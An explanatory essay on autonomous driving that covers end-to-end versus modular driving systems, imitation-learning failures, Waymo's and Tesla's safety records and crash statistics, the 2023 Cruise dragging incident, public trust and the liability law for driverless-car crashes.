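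An end-to-end system is one trained network that maps sensor data to a path or control commands, so engineers don't have to design a list of objects. If a cyclist's glance over the shoulder helps predict what human drivers did next, the network can learn to use it even if no engineer thought about glances. More recordings of cyclists should also make the whole system better at handling them.

When this system passes a cyclist too closely, though, engineers may have no separate prediction of the cyclist's movement to inspect. They usually have to retrain the network with more examples and then check that they haven't made it worse somewhere else. To guarantee three feet of clearance, they need a second program that checks the network's output.

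### From ALVINN to cars that reason in words

End-to-end driving is decades old. Pomerleau's 1989 paper *ALVINN* described a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon that chose a steering direction from a camera image and laser range readings. After half an hour of training on simulated road images, it followed roads about as well as systems his colleagues had spent many months tuning by hand. It steered a van along a 400-meter path through woods at about one mile per hour, but at a fork it could swing back and forth between the two branches.

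NVIDIA tried the idea again with far more data and computing power. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network on about 72 hours of human driving. It steered by itself for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each human intervention takes six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, 98% means that somebody has to step in every five minutes.

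Neither network was close to replacing a driver, and the tools to improve on them arrived slowly. *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024) traces these tools from the viewpoint of Waymo, where Dolgov is co-chief executive. Image-recognition networks improved sharply around 2012, which helped the cars identify what was around them. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and helped the cars predict what other road users would do and plan their own driving. A company that had relied entirely on one network in 2012 would also have had to wait for these advances.

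In 2023 a research system called UniAD combined the two designs. It kept separate parts for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but put them in one network and trained them to support the final plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this a conceptual turning point. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD's developers tested it only against recorded drives, so the tests couldn't show how its mistakes would affect the rest of a drive. Later work supports training the parts together. In *UniTeD* (2026), a system that learned perception and planning jointly scored 2.8 points higher on a driving benchmark than a version that kept them separate.

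In early 2024, Tesla released a version of Full Self-Driving in which a neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets.

The same year, Waymo's researchers built EMMA on top of Gemini, Google's general model for text and images. EMMA takes camera images and a few words of context, such as "turn left", and writes the car's future positions as text. It can also write an explanation, which for the cyclist might be that she is moving left around a van and the car should slow down.

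Training EMMA to give such explanations improved its driving plans. But Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference, after training, between giving the explanation before the path and giving it afterward. The text may therefore be a poor record of how the model arrived at the path, and engineers can't rely on it as they do on a pipeline's list of objects. EMMA also couldn't use lidar or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional driving models.

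Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design its cars use now, which combines modular and end-to-end elements. A fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data. A slower part, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside that vehicle is physically clear. Waymo trains the whole system together, but it still produces lists of objects and road features, which a separate program uses to check each planned path.

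Researchers are still developing models that handle language and driving together, as in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Such models may not make much use of the language. Changing the wording of instructions has little effect on similar models that control robot arms, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026).

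### Why copying good drivers isn't enough

The simplest way to train an end-to-end system is to have it imitate people. It learns from recordings of what human drivers saw and what they did in response. But good drivers rarely get into bad positions, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of them.

If the car drifts slightly toward the parked van, it enters a position that its training data barely covers. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it somewhere even less familiar. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the mathematics, which Ross and Bagnell had worked out in an earlier paper. Let ε be the chance that the system errs at any one step while it is in situations the human driver would have been in. Over a drive of *T* steps, it has about *T*ε chances to leave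 familiar territory. Each could lead to up to *T* mistakes, so the total can reach *T*²ε.

A system that errs once in 10,000 steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 1,000 steps if no mistake led to another. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the average could be as high as 100, and that upper limit would be 100 times higher for a drive ten times as long.

This is a worst case. If the car can get back to a normal position within a few steps, the total grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. So engineers need to teach the system to recover, as Pomerleau recognized in 1989. NVIDIA's team did this with extra cameras on the left and right. The side views looked like what the car would see if it had drifted, and the team paired them with steering that would bring it back within two seconds.

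Ross and colleagues proposed a more general remedy called DAgger. The partly trained system drives, an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reached, and engineers add those examples to the training data, retrain the system, and repeat. They tested this on a racing game with a track floating in space. A system that only copied a human player kept falling off, and more laps of human play didn't help because the laps were so alike. A system trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds, each based on a single lap.

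A program can learn from its mistakes in a game, which resets the kart when it falls, but nobody can let an unfinished car drift toward cyclists on a real street to find out what it does next. Waymo now does much of this work in simulation. Software called the Critic also searches recordings of its driverless cars for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives, retrains on them and tests the result. Waymo says no amount of simulation or driving with a test driver can replace experience from driverless operation. If so, a company needs driverless cars on the road to get the data that best improves them, but it can't responsibly put them there until they already drive safely.

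Another weakness of imitation is that a network can learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver's braking almost perfectly by watching the light. But when it drives by itself, the light stays off, so it never brakes for pedestrians. It would drive better if it had been trained with the dashboard covered.

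This also happens without a contrived light. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video-game city that compared two networks, only one of which was given the car's recent path. That network better predicted what the human driver would do. But when the two networks drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

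A related fault could affect the car behind our cyclist. In most recordings, a car that is stopped at one moment is still stopped a moment later, so a network that receives the car's speed as an input can learn to stay stopped. Researchers have found fixes for particular cases, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that none has been shown to work in the others.

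### How much does more data help?

If driving improves predictably with more data and computing power, companies might be able to solve some of these problems by spending more on both. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested this at Waymo with 447,000 hours (51 years) of driving by safety drivers. They trained 84 transformers of different sizes to predict the next 11 seconds of traffic from the previous five.

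The models' prediction error fell along a power law as training computation increased, much as it does for language models. Waymo would make the best use of ten times as much computation with a model about four times as large and nearly three times as much data. The team then let versions of the models drive in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or traveled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell steadily as training computation increased, which is encouraging because several earlier studies had found that better predictions didn't reliably lead to better driving.

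The study is stronger evidence for learned planning than for a single end-to-end network. Its models received the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights from Waymo's perception software, rather than working from camera images.

The improvement also seemed to be approaching a limit. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether this was because traffic is partly unpredictable or because their data was limited. They tested too narrow a range of computation to forecast how fast failures would keep falling, so nobody can use the results to calculate how much computation it would take to cut failures by another factor of ten.

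The best models were about one-fiftieth the size of a language model trained with the same amount of computation. Patel had attributed the small size of driving models to the need to react quickly, but the study suggests that a small model may also be the most efficient choice for this task.

### Waymo, Tesla and the "false summit"

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls trying to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". The post argues that better AI offers no shortcut, partly because people who supervise a car may unconsciously smooth over novel situations, so the company never learns what the car would have done alone.

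Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) described the post as a direct jab at Tesla, though the post named no rivals. Tesla uses an end-to-end system and only cameras. Waymo says safe driverless service at scale needs lidar and radar as well as cameras. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings precisely, and radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the pure end-to-end systems Waymo had tried did not meet its safety bar.

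Tesla argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be sufficient. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had an early start because it could load a car with sensors, but that Tesla's strategy is "more scalable" and the industry will come to look more like Tesla. He led the team that built Tesla's system, so he isn't neutral either. Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted standards that its rivals can't yet meet.

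Extra sensors help a car see in fog, but they would not have prevented the best-known failures, in which the software misjudged what the sensors had picked up. The radar on Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, and Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes with every sensor Waymo recommends.

The two companies' software is also less different than the argument suggests. Waymo has replaced many small models with a few large ones and now calls the industry's early approach "modular spaghetti". Dolgov told George that people wrongly treat end-to-end learning as an either-or choice. He thinks it can quickly produce a great demonstration or a driver assistance system, but that full autonomy takes much more work. Waymo mainly adds more sensors, detailed maps and a separate check on every planned path.

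Tesla's recent progress is the best evidence that the newer design is faster, since Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin a little over a year after switching to a learned planner. But Tesla had already spent years collecting data from customers' cars, and Waymo opened its driverless service well before anyone had an end-to-end system capable of running one. A company starting today might well move faster with one large network, but it is hard to see how that design could have sped up a company starting in 2012.

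### Did the decade go on common sense?

If Patel is right that general models now supply the perception and common sense that car companies had to build, software agents can avoid much of the delay that self-driving cars faced.

The history gives this some support. Waymo's cars got better as image networks, transformers and language models arrived, and most of those advances came from outside the car industry. EMMA matched or beat specialized systems on several driving tests, partly because it was built on Gemini, which had already been trained on a broad range of information about the world.

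In 2015, before transformers existed, a Google car drove a blind man through Austin. Its perception was already good enough for an ordinary trip, five years before the public could book such a trip. Dolgov says that getting started with the latest technology is fairly easy, and that the really hard problems are in the last 0.0001%.

Waymo's recent record also shows that general knowledge by itself can be of little help. In its August 2026 post, Waymo said that models trained with Gemini become crucial when a police officer directs traffic by hand, which is close to Patel's example of common sense. Three months later it recalled its whole fleet because cars might not stay stopped for such signals. In the collision that led to the recall, the car apparently interpreted the officer's gesture correctly but failed to keep acting on it. Waymo hasn't explained what part, if any, the Gemini-based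 model played.

Karpathy doubted this part of Patel's argument. He did concede that a special-purpose system like a self-driving car may be harder to build in some ways, because its abilities don't emerge from something more general that developers are already training at scale.

Agents may gain more from general models than cars do. Waymo says these models are too slow to control a car in real time and have too little spatial awareness, but neither limit matters much to an agent that fixes an online shop's checkout page. Compounding errors are more likely to be a problem for agents too. An agent that misreads the code at the start of a long task bases its later steps on that mistake, and recordings of competent programmers may contain few examples of how to recover.

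## How safe are driverless cars, and does the public believe it?

Driverless cars make the roads safer if they crash less often, or less badly, than human drivers do over the same distance. But the worst crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record proves much.

### How many miles would prove it?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

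Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its cars were as dangerous as human-driven ones, which have a chance *F* of a death in each mile, the probability of this record would be (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*nF*). To be 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is below the human one, this probability must be at most 5%. So *nF* must be at least ln 20, or about 3, and *n* at least about 3/*F*. At the human death rate, that is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

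Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly that far by the end of June 2026, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The simple count includes such deaths regardless of who was at fault. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

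Demonstrating a particular improvement takes even longer. If driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than people, a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were better. If they had half as many deaths per mile, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would reach that distance in a little over four years.

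Researchers can judge safety much sooner from injuries than from deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. The clean-record test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in a week. Crashes that set off an airbag are also common enough to compare, and there is less dispute about whether an airbag went off than about whether someone was hurt.

### Where "95% fewer" comes from

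Waymo claimed in a post on September 24, 2026, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The figures come from Waymo's safety data page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives the reductions, which can be used to estimate the number of crashes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence range |
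|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's counts but not for mistakes in the figures for human drivers. The headline number is based on three crashes, and two more would have lowered it to 91%. Waymo also doesn't classify a crash as serious if it can't get the police report in time, so the count of serious crashes could still rise.

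Luck is an unlikely explanation, however, because the figure changed little as the mileage grew. It was 90% over 127 million miles. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported 92% over 170 million, and Quartz (2026) reported 94% over 220 million.

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo drives, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

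Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy, which if anything favors the human drivers.

Waymo's employees did this analysis. They have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and let anyone download the data, but the journals reviewed earlier data covering fewer miles, not each update of the page.

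### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65.

Waymo does least well in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), driverless cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The first figure is evidence against the idea that the cars brake so abruptly that people run into them. Other people's mistakes probably cause most of the remaining rear-end crashes, and a driverless car can only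 partly avoid these.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found much the same without using mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash reports by type, then compared the mix of types with that in a national sample of police reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

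### What outsiders found

The most useful independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a nonprofit that crash-tests new cars. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of the crashes worth reporting, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

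By this standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's own for a later and larger set of miles. The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's result may partly reflect inconsistency in which crashes get reported to the police.

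Insurance claims also provide evidence about safety, and they don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

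These studies aren't fully independent of one another. IIHS used the mileage that Waymo volunteers and the crash reports that Waymo files, and Waymo helped with the insurance study. If Waymo hid crashes, IIHS might not notice. But hiding an injury crash from NHTSA would be illegal and hard to sustain, since the other people in the crash have their own lawyers and insurers.

### Tesla and Zoox

Outsiders can't do the same calculation for most of Waymo's rivals. IIHS found 10 crashes involving Zoox cars that a human driver would probably have reported, but Zoox doesn't publish its mileage, so its crash rate is unknown.

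Tesla has released enough mileage data for a rough estimate of how often its taxis crash. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. Most of the cars still had an employee on board during that period. Fortune concluded that the taxis crashed four or eight times as often as human drivers, depending on which of two human crash rates it used.

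The comparison is unfair to Tesla in at least two ways. Companies had to report very minor contacts that few people would report. The "eight times" figure also seems to divide all US crashes by all US miles, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, this method counts one crash in 200 miles, even though each driver crashed after 100. A taxi company counts every crash involving its own cars, so the fair human figure is one crash per 100 miles. Correcting for this lowers the figure from eight times to about five.

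Later data suggest a somewhat lower crash rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes in nearly two million miles without a supervisor in the car, or roughly one every 80,000 miles. A remote employee was driving in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes to date. Motorhead, a pseudonymous analyst, is a persistent critic of Tesla, but the counts come from NHTSA's data.

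Many of these crashes were trivial. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, mentions one with an SUV at 0.4 mph, though another at 5 mph sent someone to the hospital. Waymo's cars would have between one and two injury crashes over two million miles, so Tesla's driverless fleet has not yet driven far enough for a useful comparison of injuries. Tesla also advertises low crash rates for Full Self-Driving in customers' cars, but those figures are for a human and a computer driving together. Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA in June that Tesla's safety data had "serious statistical problems".

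### Safer than whom, and where?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a bar for driverless cars. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but says nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

By a rough estimate, drunk drivers alone can't account for the gap. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure of 41% for the share of fatal crashes that involve alcohol. If the same share of serious crashes involved alcohol and we removed them all, human drivers would still be expected to have about 34 serious crashes. Waymo had three, which is about 91% fewer.

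Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. The benchmark largely accounts for this within Waymo's cities by using human crashes from the same areas. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it can't show how the cars would do elsewhere. The IIHS study left out freeways, according to Auto Service World, and so does Waymo's own comparison. California's freeway ban therefore doesn't contradict the safety figures.

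Empty cars also make the injury numbers look better, since a crash can't hurt passengers who aren't there. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explained some 42% of the difference in how often crashes injured someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. This is a good answer, because empty cars may make a given crash less harmful but can't explain why there are so many fewer hard collisions.

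A harder objection is that crash counts leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as when a stalled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during San Francisco's power cut, or when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Waymo's comparison also excludes any crash in which its car touched nothing, even if the car's behavior contributed to it. Police data on human drivers has the same gap, but dozens of human drivers rarely block a street at once. It would probably take a great many delayed ambulances to cancel out the benefit of 841 avoided injury crashes, though nobody has worked out how many.

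On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They probably also prevent deaths, but this is unproven.

### The crash that ended Cruise

A single crash decided the future of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, and good safety statistics would probably not have saved it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, but without mileage data it could not tell whether they were safer than human drivers.

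At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of an empty, self-driving Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic, as a Level 4 car is supposed to do after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, and she was severely injured. A human driver would almost certainly have stayed stopped or got out to look.

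Cruise's staff learned of the dragging within hours. The next day the company met city, state and federal officials. According to the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, more than 100 employees already knew, but nobody at those meetings told the officials about it. Cruise's managers planned to play the full video without describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. Cruise also gave journalists an account that blamed the human driver, and showed them footage that ended before the dragging.

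California's DMV said the video it saw on October 3 stopped at the first impact and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars. The company estimated that a similar collision might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, too rarely to show up in any crash rate it could have published.

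Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Federal authorities judged the company's written reports, which had left out the dragging, more harshly. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid another $500,000. Cruise never offered the public driverless rides again, and General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024.

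The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Cruise was hurt more by losing the trust of regulators, who rely mostly on what a company tells them because it holds the video, sensor logs and mileage records. Cruise might have lost its permits for a while even if it had been candid, because the injuries were terrible and its software was at fault. But it could then have fixed the software and asked for the permits back with its credibility intact.

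### A child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who stood up and walked to the sidewalk with minor injuries. Waymo called emergency services, reported the crash to NHTSA and kept its service running.

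Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the impact had over 80% less energy than it would have had with such a driver. The model is Waymo's own, but the claim is plausible because a computer can start braking sooner than a person.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was near a school at a busy hour, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles close by. A careful parent might have driven down that street at 10 mph and not hit the child. A model of how a driver brakes from 17 mph tests only the driver's reactions, not whether a cautious driver would have been going slower.

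### Do people trust the cars?

Most Americans don't trust driverless cars. In early 2025 AAA, the motoring association, found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, while 61% would be afraid to. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2021, 63% of US adults said they would not want to ride in a driverless car.

Public fear of self-driving cars rose before the Cruise crash, so the crash is not the main reason for it. AAA found that the share of drivers who were afraid jumped from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the crash, and was 66% in early 2024, shortly after it. The crash led to Cruise's closure without visibly changing national opinion because regulators and the company's owner, rather than the public, had the power to close it.

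People who have ridden in driverless cars think much better of them than people who haven't. In a 2025 survey by the research firm J.D. Power, about three-quarters of robotaxi riders had confidence in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with about a fifth of non-riders. Some of this gap must exist because people who distrust the cars are less likely to order one, but familiarity seems to matter too. In San Francisco, polls by the advocacy group GrowSF found that support for driverless taxis rose from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in 2025, a change that differences in who chose to ride can't fully explain.

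Being safer than average has not been enough to win public trust, partly because few people compare the car with an average driver. A sober, careful driver already has a lower risk than average, so a car only slightly safer than average could increase their risk. Waymo's margin is large enough to answer that worry for most people, but only if they believe the figures. Fortune (2026) cites evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. It also quotes David Zipper of MIT, who wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. His comment predates the IIHS study, which makes his doubt harder to sustain for Waymo but not for its rivals.

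Public trust also depends on the kind of failure. People can imagine being distracted and hitting the car in front, but not dragging someone along the street because they had mistaken her for damage to the door. They also have some reason to treat one strange failure by a driverless car as more informative than one drunk driver's crash, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software and a fault in one probably affects thousands.

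RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues against waiting for such failures to disappear. If the cars are already somewhat safer than human drivers, each year of delay allows deaths they could have prevented, and early use also helps developers improve the cars. The argument is sound if the cars are in fact safer and people keep using them. Cruise complicates the argument, because a company that deploys early and then loses regulators' trust can end up with no cars on the road.

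## Who pays when no human was in control?

Even a self-driving car that crashes far less often than human drivers do will injure someone, and somebody will have to pay. According to Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead*, traditional motor insurance covers damage that is the driver's fault. The victim shows that the driver was negligent (did not take reasonable care), and the driver's insurer pays.

A driverless car has no driver to blame, so the victim of a crash usually has to claim against a company. The victim can claim under product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. This doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless, but the victim does have to prove that the product was defective, which can be very expensive when the product is software.

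### One crash, two claims

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Her claim would have been quite different if a human taxi driver had done the same.

| | Human taxi driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | The driver and the taxi company | Cruise and its parent, General Motors |
| What her lawyer must show | The driver carelessly moved off, which made her injuries worse | The software had a defect, which made her injuries worse |
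| Main evidence | Witnesses, video and the driver's own account | Sensor logs, design documents, test results and records of remote assistance |
| Who pays | The taxi company's insurer | Cruise, from insurance or its own funds |

Jurors could judge the taxi driver from their own experience, because everyone knows not to drive on after running someone over, but they would need a legal test to judge the software. *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* (Cowan, 2026) describes two that California uses. A design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

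The woman would have had a good case under the first test, since hardly anyone expects a car to drive off with a person underneath it. Her lawyer could argue under the second test that the car should have stayed still until a remote assistant had checked the cameras. Cruise could reply that a car that blocks traffic after every minor bump is also dangerous, and both sides would need experts to argue about which design was safer.

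Cowan, who represents injured people, also recommends suing the company for negligence, which he considers easier to prove than a product defect. A lawyer can argue that the company tested too little, ignored earlier incidents or supervised its remote staff badly. So negligence still matters in these cases, but the claim now concerns the company's conduct instead of a driver's.

Either claim depends on evidence the company holds, and Cowan expects companies to resist handing it over by calling it proprietary. An end-to-end system makes either claim even harder to prove, because there may be no faulty line of code to find. Suppose experts and document requests cost $150,000. A lawyer might spend that on a claim worth $10 million, but nobody would spend it on a $40,000 claim for a broken wrist. If the law treated the company as the driver, as Bryant Walker Smith proposes, the person with the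 broken wrist would only have to show that the car drove carelessly.

Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*, so no court decided the case.

She could have taken Cruise to court because she had never agreed to its terms of service. Riders often can't, because they have accepted terms like Waymo's, which require customers to take injury claims to private arbitration. In 2026, a California appeals court enforced similar terms against an injured Cruise rider in *Wilkins v. Cruise*, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026).

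### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict concerns driver assistance, where a human was supposed to be in control. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

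McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. They argued that the car should have had a geofence to keep Autopilot off roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement.

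The case also shows that evidence can be hard to get. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. The judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. They also warn that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars stop for phantom threats, and that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

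The brief's point about phantom braking is reasonable. Its claim that no ordinary buyer would have expected the other two features is less convincing, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a driver-facing camera and a limit to mapped freeways.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the total award against Tesla to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

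Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, but since the Miami verdict it has settled several cases before they reached a jury:

- In September 2025 it settled with the family of a teenager who died in a 2019 crash involving a Model 3 on Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025).
- By July 2026 it had settled over Johna Story, the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash involving Tesla's automation. A car using Full Self-Driving hit her in Arizona in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).
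- In September 2026 it settled over Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck in California. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

Tesla did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't work out what an average crash costs it. But the Miami verdict showed that a company can owe a great deal even when jurors put two-thirds of the blame on the driver.

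### Paying the victim first

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to compensate the people hurt. Victims don't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The expensive dispute about the software is then between two companies that can afford it, and it happens after the victim has a right to payment.

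The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame. It can refuse to cover the injuries of an owner who knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, but it still has to pay any stranger the car hit.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a requirement that every authorized car have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with good finances and a good reputation that is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but loses that immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time. The government aims to have the whole scheme working in 2027, according to Carrilho (2026), so it is too early to know how easily insurers will recover their money.

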